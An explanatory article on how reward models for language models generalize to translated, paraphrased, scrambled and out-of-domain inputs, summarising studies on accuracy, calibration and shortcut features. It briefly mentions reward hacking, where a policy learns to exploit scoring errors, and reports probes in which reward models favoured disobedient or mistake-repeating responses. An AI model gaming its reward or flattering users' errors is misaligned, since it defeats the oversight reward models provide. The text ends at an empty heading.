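# How reward models for language models generalize to new tasks, domains and languages

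## What reward models do and how their errors on new inputs are measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt, such as a question or a text to summarize, and one response, and returns a number. A higher number means a better response by the standard reflected in the training data. Developers use reward models when a simple program cannot check the response. For example, a script can run code against its tests or compare a sum with an answer key, but it cannot judge the quality of a summary. Developers therefore collect comparisons between responses, made by people or other language models, and train a reward model to predict them.

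*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses of reward models. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. In data labelling, the reward model replaces a human annotator, marking which of two responses is better or discarding weak examples before another model trains on the rest.

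The same scoring error has different effects in these settings. In best-of-N selection it produces one bad answer, and in labelling it puts one bad example into a dataset. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, because the optimizer pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake, which researchers call reward hacking. In all of these settings, the reward model has to score text that no annotator has compared, and much of that text differs from the training data.

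### Training from preference pairs

The usual training example is a preference pair: one prompt x and two responses, of which an annotator has marked one as better. To turn such pairs into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y1 to y2 is

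P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, this amounts to minimizing the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

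Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of the same news story 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is σ(1.5), or about 82%. If the annotator did prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, and training changes the model little. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and training narrows the gap between the scores and eventually reverses their order.

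Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same result, since the formula uses only the difference. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so a score of 2.0 for a poem need not mean the same as a score of 2.0 for a proof. Nor does the loss take into account why a response was preferred. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores. A feature like length, which predicts the preferred response in the training data but isn't what makes it better, is called a shortcut. Relying on length does little harm until the reward model has to score responses whose length doesn't match their quality.

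### Types of reward model

Nearly all reward models start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. A scalar reward model replaces the part of the backbone that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. A generative reward model keeps that part and writes a critique, a verdict or just the word "yes" or "no". The score comes from that text or from the probability of the word.

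Reward models also differ in how much of a response each score covers. An outcome reward model estimates whether a whole solution is correct, and its training labels usually come only from the final answer. A process reward model scores each step, so it can locate the first mistake, but it requires labels for the steps. Both kinds can be scalar or generative.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that generative reward models are more robust on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues mostly agree, and cite a comparison between a generative and a scalar reward model that shared a backbone and were trained on grade-school mathematics. When the models picked among 32 solutions to harder competition problems, the generative model's picks were correct 44.6% of the time and the scalar model's about 39%. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*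 notes that generative models tend to score lower than other types on reward-model benchmarks. The advantage probably depends on the task, because writing out a check helps more with a derivation than with a judgment of tone.

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model can itself be used as an implicit reward model. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, times a constant β. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with scalar ones. The two did about equally well on data like the training data, but on data from other distributions the implicit models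 were 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 at worst.

### How new inputs differ from the training data

Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. Out-of-distribution inputs vary widely in how they differ from the training data, so it helps to first identify which part of the input has changed.

In a prompt shift, the prompts change while the responses come from the same kind of source. Lin and colleagues produced one by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. Prompt shifts also happen when a developer trains a reward model on questions from one field and uses it to label answers to questions from another, or when users ask things that the people who collected the training data did not think of.

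In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source. Lin and colleagues created one by having a Llama 3 model write new responses to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons. Response shifts are almost impossible to avoid in reinforcement learning, because the reward model learned from a fixed set of responses, while every update changes the policy that writes the new ones. More effective training moves the policy further from where it began.

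A new subject changes both the prompts and the responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models on UltraFeedback and then tested them on mathematics and code, which is a domain shift. Across six backbones of one to eight billion parameters, the models' accuracy at ranking pairs of responses fell from 75.2% on held-out chat data to 62.1%, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, the researchers kept the chat prompts but had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Accuracy fell to 66.5%, although the meaning of the responses stayed roughly the same. Much of a drop that seems to come from an unfamiliar subject can therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

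Training and test problems can differ in difficulty even within a single subject. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern-completion puzzle, and tested them on much harder ones. This shift arises in practice because people can label easy problems cheaply and reliably, but most want help with problems they cannot check themselves.

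A language shift occurs when a user writes, or a policy answers, in a language absent from the preference data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied this shift by translating English prompts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. Because they could translate the prompt, the response or both, they could also separate the effects of a shift in each, which an ordinary change of language does not allow.

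### Measures of accuracy and calibration

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. Pairwise accuracy counts every correctly ranked pair equally, however large or small the gap between the two scores.

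Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response that the reward model scores highest, out of N, is correct. Some benchmarks fix the N responses in advance and include one good response among them. In other tests a policy writes the responses, so the result also depends on the policy. The reward model can affect the result only on prompts where some of the N responses are correct and others are wrong.

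People often read a drop between two benchmarks as a failure to generalize, but part of it may come from the format. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, offer four responses per prompt, of which one is good, where most earlier benchmarks offer two. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. What a competent model loses takes a short calculation. Assume that the scores of good and bad responses both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, and that the average good response scores d standard deviations higher. The difference between one good and one bad score has standard deviation s√2, so

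pairwise accuracy = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires d ≈ 1.81. To win against three bad responses, the good one must beat the highest of them. If the good response scores z standard deviations above the average bad one, each bad response falls below it with probability Φ(z), and all three do so with probability Φ(z)³. Averaging Φ(z)³ over the possible values of z, which centre on 1.81, gives about 78%.

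A reward model can therefore go from 90% on a pairwise benchmark to 78% on a one-in-four benchmark without becoming worse and without any shift in the data. The result is a little higher than 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, because the three comparisons share the same good response. If that response beats one rival, it probably scored high and is likely to beat the others too. Weaker models lose more, with a pairwise accuracy of 75% corresponding to about 54% in the one-in-four format. Adjusting for chance does not remove the gap, since 90% is four fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score in the pairwise format, while 78% is only about seven tenths of the way in the one-in-four format. The conversion is rough, because real scores are not exactly normally distributed and some wrong answers are harder to tell from the good one, but it is still a better baseline than assuming that the two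 percentages mean the same thing.

Even when reward models' accuracies are compared fairly, they may not predict how well the models work in a particular use. Liu and colleagues cite rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 between results on the original RewardBench, a widely used pairwise benchmark, and performance in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on RewardBench 2 with accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. Accuracy on the training prompts was a much better predictor of which reward model would improve the policy most, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement. It is therefore better to test a reward model on prompts and responses close to those it will score.

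Accuracy also leaves out how sure the model was. By the Bradley-Terry formula, every pair of scores implies a probability, and LeVine and colleagues take the larger of the two responses' probabilities as the model's confidence. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the facts: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure it, LeVine and colleagues sort the predictions into ten equal bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

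ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs of responses. It reports a confidence of 0.95 for 60 of them but ranks only 51 of those correctly, which is 85%. For the other 40 it reports a confidence of 0.65 and ranks 26 correctly, which is 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Low calibration error alone does not make a model useful, because a model that guesses and always reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The dangerous case is a model whose accuracy falls on new inputs while its confidence stays the same, because its output then gives the user no warning.

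A change in the policy does not always cause such a failure. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked calibration through a full run of reinforcement learning, in which the reward was an estimated probability that a single answer was correct. The calibrated reward had an error of 0.074 on 25,600 answers from the changing policy, checked against an answer key, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge on the same backbone. The average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not found answers that the reward systematically overrated. This is encouraging, but 100 steps with one small policy is a mild test.

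### Missing ability and unused ability

When a reward model fails on new inputs, the cause may lie in its backbone or in the reward training. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that judges Spanish instructions badly. The backbone may have had too little Spanish in its pretraining data to distinguish good answers from bad ones, in which case more English preference pairs will not help. Or the backbone may handle Spanish well, but the reward training tied the score to features that work only for English. In that case a bigger backbone may not help, and different training data or a different way of reading out the score may be enough.

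One way to tell the cases apart is to tune the same backbone on a few hundred examples from the new domain, as in the elicitation metric of Clymer and colleagues. If accuracy rises sharply, the backbone probably already had the ability. This inference can be wrong, because even a little tuning can teach the model a new skill or a shortcut in the new data. Clymer and colleagues found signs of new learning on some simple tasks.

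Razin and colleagues give cleaner evidence that reward training can leave an ability unused. They trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same backbones, on the same data and with the same loss, to score agreement with a statement above disagreement. Both types ranked every pair correctly on the original wordings. When the responses were paraphrased, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The scalar models' success shows that the backbones represented the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, even though the implicit models' scores failed to reflect it on the paraphrases.

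Implicit models can also do better than scalar models. In the same study, after training on chat, the implicit models reached 72.0% on mathematics and code, while the scalar models reached 62.1%. About ten points of the scalar models' shortfall therefore cannot come from a lack of ability in the backbone, because the implicit models used the same backbone.

The choice of backbone still matters a great deal. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had different strengths depending on the language model they started from, even within one model family. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama group favoured words about agency and the Gemma group favoured words about communion, or ties to other people, and the pretrained models already showed the same difference. Where the preference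 data give no guidance, as on a new kind of prompt, such a leaning may well determine which response scores higher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models both on held-out data from their training domain and on domains absent from their training, because a high score in the training domain can reflect either a general ability to judge quality or only patterns specific to one dataset.

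## A summary-scoring model given translated and scrambled text

LeVine and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prompt shift with response shift, though on a narrow task. They took a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, and tested it on a dataset of summary pairs that human annotators had compared. The model is built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its training data included English summaries from the same dataset, so the researchers could treat English as in-distribution.

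### Translated texts and summaries

The researchers used OPUS-MT, a family of open machine-translation models, to translate the source texts (the prompts), the summaries or both. They kept the human labels, assuming that the better summary in English would still be better after translation. The table gives averages over French, Spanish and German.

| Source text | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
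|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the source text lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Accuracy with translated summaries was similar across languages, at 66.4% in Spanish, 65.5% in French and 65.2% in German. (The survey by Liu and colleagues wrongly attributes the fall to 65.7% to random word replacement rather than translation.) Translating the source text as well as the summaries lowered accuracy by another 1.1 to 1.6 points in all three languages. This suggests that the drop wasn't simply caused by the model failing to match a summary in one language to a text in another.

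Part of the difference between prompts and responses comes from how pairwise accuracy works. Both summaries in a pair share one source text, so translating it may move both scores together and leave the ranking unchanged. Translating the summaries changes each score separately, and those errors don't cancel. The small loss of accuracy from translated source texts therefore doesn't prove that the scores stayed accurate. If a system discards every response below a fixed score, a prompt shift could make its decisions much worse even when pairwise accuracy barely changes.

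The calibration errors follow a different pattern from the accuracies. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, its confidence was about 87% in English and 86% with translated summaries, so it barely changed, although accuracy fell by almost seven points. With translated source texts, confidence fell to about 81% while accuracy fell by only two points, which would explain why calibration improved.

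These numbers come from one model and one dataset, and the standard deviations that LeVine and colleagues report measure only the spread between languages. Machine translation can also smooth over a clumsy sentence or introduce a mistake, so the annotators' label for the English version may be wrong for the translation. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore come from wrong labels rather than bad scoring.

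### Scrambled words and overconfidence

Translation produces roughly a single level of shift. To vary the level, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with a set probability. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship can be fixed gains the words "juryman vasty" and ends with "trombidiid" as the word for what the relationship can be, and at 75% it is hardly a sentence. They ran each test ten times with different random changes.

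Scrambling the source texts lowered accuracy somewhat and left calibration almost unchanged. Even completely random source texts did less damage than the researchers expected. Much of the score must therefore depend on the summary alone, for instance on its fluency or length. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary Bradley-Terry training cannot prevent the response from dominating the score in this way.

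Scrambling the summaries had a less consistent effect. At low levels of scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was more overconfident than on clean English. At high levels, confidence also fell sharply, closing the gap with accuracy, and the model was better calibrated than on clean text.

A likely reason is that light damage removes the details that decide which summary is better but leaves most of the features that determine the score. Suppose a clean pair has a score gap of 1.5, which corresponds to 82% confidence. Replacing one word can destroy the fact that made one summary right while leaving the gap close to 1.5. Heavy damage turns both summaries into strings of unrelated words with nearly equal scores. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52% confidence, which is about right for a model that is now guessing. The good calibration on heavily scrambled text is therefore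 useful only as a warning not to trust the ranking.

The model handled translated text much like text with a scrambling probability of about 15%, a level at which it was overconfident. LeVine and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that pretraining on several languages gave the backbone similar internal representations for a sentence and its translation, so that reward training in English partly carried over. Simpler cues may explain some of the result, since names, numbers and relative length mostly survive translation.

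LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real distribution shift, and they say it is unclear whether the labels are still correct at high levels of scrambling. Even at low levels, a changed word can spoil the better summary, so that a correct judgment counts as an error. But bad labels are probably not the whole explanation for the model's overconfidence, because translation produced the same overconfidence and most labels should still be correct after translation.

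### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with the energy score

Since confidence stays high on mildly unusual summaries, a user needs some other warning. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, a measure that researchers developed for image and text classifiers. For a prompt x with responses y1 and y2 it is

S = −ln(e^r(x, y1) + e^r(x, y2)).

The higher of the two scores dominates the sum, so S is roughly that score with its sign reversed. The idea is that training raises the scores of responses like the good ones in the training data, so a pair in which neither response scores well is probably unlike that data. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give S = −2.2, while scores of −1.0 and −2.5 give S = 0.8. The gap is 1.5 in both cases, so the confidence is the same and only the energy score differs. Calculating the energy score requires only the two scores, so a developer can use it without access to the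 reward model's internals or training data.

Energy detected unfamiliar pairs only modestly well. The usual measure is the chance that a random unfamiliar pair gets a higher energy than a random familiar one, where guessing gives 50%. It was 73% for translated summaries, 63% for translated source texts and 77% when both were translated. A threshold set, as is usual, to pass 95% of the familiar pairs would also pass about 71% of the pairs with translated summaries and 60% of those with both texts translated. Detection improved as the researchers scrambled more words, so it works worst on mildly unusual text, where a warning would be most useful.

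The energy score also has a problem in principle, because two poor summaries in plain English should both score low, and it can't distinguish them from two good summaries in an unfamiliar style. A developer could use it to send doubtful pairs to a human annotator, but many of those pairs would be ordinary bad writing.

### Other evidence on prompts and responses

Lin and colleagues tested their prompt and response shifts separately on a reward model built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B. For the response shift, GPT-4 labelled the new Llama 3 answers afresh, which avoids the main weakness of translation. However, the researchers wanted to compare scalar with implicit reward models, not one shift with the other, and they published the results as bar charts without values. Exact values still wouldn't show which shift lowers performance more, because the prompt shift used a model trained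 on summaries and the response shift used a model trained on chat, so the two drops have different starting points. Summaries of news articles also differ from summaries of Reddit posts, so the prompt shift changed the responses somewhat too.

Lin and colleagues do report values for mixed shifts, where a model trained on one preference dataset is tested on five others. Across three backbones and three training sets, the scalar models lost between 3 and 14 points on average, but some of that loss arose because the test pairs were harder to rank. The Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.4% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. A model trained on Arena itself scored 74.1% on the same test, so the UltraFeedback model's drop came from the difficulty of the Arena pairs. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations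 that people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, the UltraFeedback model scored only 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on HH-RLHF, so that loss does reflect poor generalization. Differences in difficulty were less of a problem for LeVine and colleagues, who used the same pairs throughout and changed only the language.

In experiments relevant to the response side, Razin and colleagues trained scalar reward models on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The table shows accuracies averaged over six backbone models.

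| Test pairs | Trained on chat | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original responses | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 48.4% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 97.1% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 98.8% |

The chat-trained models lost 10.7 points on French responses to English prompts, compared with 6.8 for LeVine and colleagues. A newer and larger backbone therefore didn't guarantee a smaller loss, although 2,000 pairs is very little training data. The models lost 6.5 points on English paraphrases, around 60% of the loss on French and 70% of the loss on Spanish, so sensitivity to wording may account for much of both losses. A generative variant, which used the probability of the word "Yes" as its score, started lower, at 71.4%,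 but dropped less, to 66.0% in French and 67.2% in Spanish.

These losses are also uncertain. Each test set has 200 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about three points, and averaging over models doesn't remove it because every model was tested on the same pairs. The difference between French and Spanish could easily be chance. Razin and colleagues checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of 400 as doubtful. But an annotator may have preferred a response for its clear writing, and GPT-4.1 probably rewrote the unclear one just as clearly. The paraphrased pair would then lack the difference that the label was based on, even if both responses kept their meaning.

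The results for mathematics and code don't fit a simple ordering of prompts and responses. The chat-trained models lost no accuracy on code but performed close to chance on RewardBench mathematics, although both tests changed the prompts and the responses. The size of the score gap didn't indicate the failure on mathematics either. The gap averaged 1.09 standard deviations of the test's scores on RewardBench mathematics and only 0.41 on code. The mathematics-trained models were nearly perfect on mathematics and no better than chance on ordinary chat, in any wording or language.

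Responses therefore matter more than prompts in the case LeVine and colleagues tested, where translating the source text doesn't change what makes a summary good. Prompts matter much more when they determine which response is better. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with four responses in different styles and a separate prompt for each. For a definition of armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Two recent eight-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series ranked about 68% and 70% of such pairs correctly, so they responded to the prompt, but not reliably.

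### Why a preference carries over to new wording

Razin and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain why some shifts do so much more damage than others. A scalar reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. It then computes the score r = u · h, where u is a list of weights called the linear head and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Assume that training changes only u. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is then

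−ln σ(u · (h_chosen − h_rejected)),

and its gradient with respect to u is −g(h_chosen − h_rejected). Here g = σ(r_rejected − r_chosen), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. A training step with learning rate η moves u against the gradient, so it adds ηg(h_chosen − h_rejected) to u. The score of any other response, with hidden vector h_new, therefore changes by

Δr = ηg × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

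The formula uses hidden vectors, not words. A new response's score therefore rises if its hidden vector points the same way as the chosen response's vector minus the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either response.

Suppose a hidden vector has three entries, which represent how well a summary covers its source, whether the text is in French, and whether a mathematical derivation is correct. (Real hidden vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, without such clear meanings.) The training pair is in English, with h_chosen = (1, 0, 0) and h_rejected = (−1, 0, 0), so the difference is (2, 0, 0). If ηg is 0.1, the score of a good French summary at (0.8, 1, 0) rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, and the score of a poor one at (−0.6, 1, 0) falls by 0.12. The model now ranks the French pair correctly without any French training data. The scores of a correct derivation at (0, 0, 1)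 and a wrong one at (0, 0, −1) don't change. More English summaries of this kind won't help the model rank derivations, because every step adds a multiple of the same difference to u, which leaves the weight on the third entry unchanged.

The same arithmetic shows how translation can lower accuracy without destroying it, by making the model misrank only the pairs that are close in quality. If a fourth entry measures some habit of English phrasing, and the chosen summary happens to be one unit higher on it, the step adds 0.2 to the weight on coverage and 0.1 to the weight on phrasing. In French, that entry may vary for reasons unrelated to quality. If the better summary is 0.8 lower on it, a lead of 1.4 in coverage is still enough for the better summary to score higher, since 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. A lead of only 0.3 is not enough, since 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02.

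The formula also fits the results for prompts. Any part of the hidden vector that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference, so training never adjusts u along it. An unfamiliar prompt can then shift both scores by any amount without changing their order. Pairwise accuracy would suffer little, as LeVine and colleagues found, and the energy score would detect unfamiliar prompts poorly because it depends on the level of the scores.

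Razin and colleagues tested the account using their statements of agreement and disagreement. They took hidden vectors from the language models before any reward training and computed the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses by the widest margin. Their theory predicts that a trained head will end up pointing in this direction. The direction ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for instruction-tuned backbones and about 97% of pairs for the others.

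Developers usually train the backbone too, which moves the hidden vectors and adds architecture-dependent terms to the formula. These changes could supply a direction that the head lacks, but they didn't for the mathematics-trained models. Razin and colleagues trained those models' backbones in full, and the models still ranked only 48.7% of the chat pairs correctly.

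## Sixty-nine controlled shifts with LLaMA reward models

Clymer and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward model trained on tasks that people can check would also be right about tasks that people can't. Nobody can measure this directly, because the second kind of task has no reliable labels. They therefore built 69 shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. These shifts resemble the move from checkable to uncheckable tasks, but have known answers in both datasets. The researchers hoped that a training method that succeeds on these shifts would also succeed on tasks that people can't check.

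Most of the experiments used a scalar reward model built on LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Each source dataset supplied about 650 training pairs. The standard training method was LoRA, which freezes the language model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The reward model had to pick the response that followed the instruction better, and in most datasets one response was clearly good and the other clearly bad.

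ChatGPT wrote all the data in 24 of the datasets and part of it in 33 others, usually the rejected responses. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average. Agreement was lowest, at 61%, for a set of Reddit comments in which "better" meant more upvotes.

### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

Clymer and colleagues use the term "extreme shifts" for those that make the source and target very different without being designed to test for a particular mistake. Some change the skill, for example from Python programming to US history or from cooking to mathematics. Some change the difficulty, from easy problems to hard ones of the same kind. Others change the quality of the responses. For example, a model trained to prefer code with one bug over code with at least four must then judge better code. Some change the encoding, such as by using Spanish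 text or putting commas between all the words. Others change the context, such as from answering history questions to writing a story about a character who knows history. The last group moves to tasks that rarely appear on the internet, including a version of Python with altered rules.

Each probing shift tests for one specific failure. The source data is usually a mixture of general instructions and multiple-choice knowledge questions, where many rules would pick the right response. In the target data, the intended rule and a likely wrong one pick opposite responses. In one shift, the better response is always the shorter one in the source data and the longer one in the target data. Other probes test whether the model prefers responses that repeat a user's mistake or a popular misconception, or that give the wrong answer a person might give to a trick question.

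### Elicitation and differential elicitation

To tell missing ability from unused ability, Clymer and colleagues use three accuracies, all measured on target examples. S is the accuracy of the model trained on the source. T is the accuracy the same backbone reaches after tuning on up to 650 target examples, with the best of seven methods, and serves as an estimate of what it is capable of. Z is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training and simply picks whichever response the backbone finds more predictable, meaning the one with the higher average log-probability per token. The two metrics are

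elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Suppose S = 0.70, Z = 0.60 and T = 0.95. Elicitation is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74%, but this overstates how much of the ability the training brought out, because the predictability rule alone would have reached 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%. Differential elicitation is the remaining 0.10 / 0.95, or about 11%. Its maximum here is (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.95, or about 37%.

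Both numbers can be well above zero even when a reward model is only guessing. With T = 0.95, guessing gives an elicitation of 53%. Guessing also gets a high differential elicitation where the predictability rule is nearly always wrong. With Z = 0.05, it would be 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%.

In a few targets, a particular phrase in the prompt always goes with the correct response, which would reveal the answer during tuning. For those targets, the researchers measured T on a version without the phrase.

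### Results on the extreme shifts

Training on Python problems gave 84% accuracy on US history questions, with an elicitation of 87%. An appendix gives the accuracy as 90%, but that can't be right, because an elicitation of 87% would then put T above 100%. Elicitation was 75% when training on easy Raven's matrices and testing on much harder ones, and 96% when training on normal Python and testing on the altered version. Average elicitation over the extreme shifts was about 85%.

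The probes tested whether the model had learned a general idea of following instructions that it could apply to any subject. Average elicitation on them was only 53%, about what guessing would give.

### Results on the probes

The table shows four probes. The results for general instructions were calculated from the published differential elicitation, using S = Z + (differential elicitation × T), and may be off by a point because of rounding.

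| What the test pairs involve | Predictability rule | Trained on general instructions | Trained on one subject | Tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a wrong answer to a science question | 18% | 10% | 42% (Python) | 95% |
| An offer of money or another reward for disobeying | 48% | 50% | 46% (mathematics) | 92% |
| Common human misconceptions | 41% | 64% | 59% (Python) | 94% |
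| A mistake by the user that a response may repeat | 52% | 42% | 94% (Raven's matrices) | 97% |

The clearest failure is on explicit requests for inaccurate answers. The model trained on general instructions still preferred the accurate answer about nine times in ten. It had learned to recognize correct answers, which were also the ones that followed the instruction in nearly all of its training data.

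In a simplified example of the reward offers, the prompt is a request to name an animal that barks, with an instruction not to use capital letters even though using them would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that the models preferred blatantly disobedient responses to such prompts. But an accuracy of 50% means that the model preferred the disobedient response in only about half the pairs, so its preference was not consistent. It performed at chance on a distinction that it could learn almost perfectly from a few hundred examples.

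On misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the model did better than guessing but scored 30 points below a model tuned on the target. A model trained on Raven's matrices did far worse on trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, scoring 13%.

The puzzle-trained model's 94% on users' mistakes is harder to explain. It shows that not every reward model built on LLaMA-30B rewards repeating mistakes. The model trained on general instructions apparently learned this preference, or failed to suppress it, because of something in its source data.

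### The preference for predictable text

Across the shifts, the reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of the predictability rule. The reward model picked the response that was more likely under the backbone in 70% of target examples, but picked the one that followed the instruction in only 66%. Two judges with unrelated errors would agree on only 50% to 56% of pairs if one were right 66% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. Differences in the backbone's ability don't explain the pattern, because T was close to 100% for most targets and hardly correlated with accuracy.

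This was unexpected, because a scalar reward model has no built-in tendency to favour likely text. Its last layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels "better" and "worse" in the training data would reverse its scores.

The simplest explanation is that the model uses predictability as a shortcut. Wrong answers tend to be harder to predict because there are more ways to get an answer wrong than right. The predictability rule was right on 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probes, so training could have taught the model to use it.

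Clymer and colleagues tested this explanation and found evidence against it. If it were right, reward models should copy the rule's mistakes more closely when the rule works better on their source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. They then trained on datasets where the rule is usually wrong. This should have taught the models to prefer surprising text and produced a negative correlation on the targets, but the correlation disappeared. The second test is weaker evidence because many of those datasets are narrow, and a few repeated words may have given the models an easier shortcut.

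They suggest instead that training picks up the most prominent features in the backbone, and that these are features common in pretraining text, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person. Predictable responses often share these features, so the model seems to follow predictability without measuring it. They call their evidence for this weak.

The formula that Razin and colleagues derived for the linear head shows how prominence could matter. Suppose a hidden vector has one entry for a helpful manner and another for following the instruction. In every training pair, the better response is 3 units higher on the first and 1 unit higher on the second. With ηg = 0.1, a training step adds 0.3 to the weight on manner and 0.1 to the weight on following the instruction. In a new pair, the response that follows the instruction is 1 unit higher on the second entry but 3 units lower on the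 first. The step changes its score relative to the other response by 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.8, which pushes the model towards the wrong choice. The training data could not have corrected this, because either feature alone ranks every training pair correctly.

Later work supports the influence of pretraining more than a general preference for predictable text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces the different preferences of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to their backbones. These differences are also slow to disappear. When the researchers trained small reward models on identical data, the gap shrank during the first third of training and then stayed level. Mostly removing it took about 100,000 preference pairs. The experiment covers only one-word answers and two kinds of value, but if other leanings are as persistent, 650 pairs would barely affect them.

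*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of five reward models with the predictability of the same responses under each of ten language models. It subtracted the typical predictability under the other language models, which leaves the part specific to one model's style. Some correlations were positive and others negative. Their average size was only about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Reward models therefore respond somewhat to particular styles, but the subtraction removes most of the general predictability that the LLaMA results concerned.

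*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that language models that judge text directly also favour responses to which they assign higher probability, but it doesn't establish that probability is the cause. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and asked them which of two stories was better. On the best estimates, no fine-tuned judge moved towards the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point from its pretrained version. Fine-tuning on preferences therefore doesn't necessarily create or strengthen a bias towards predictable text.

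### Larger models and a few target examples

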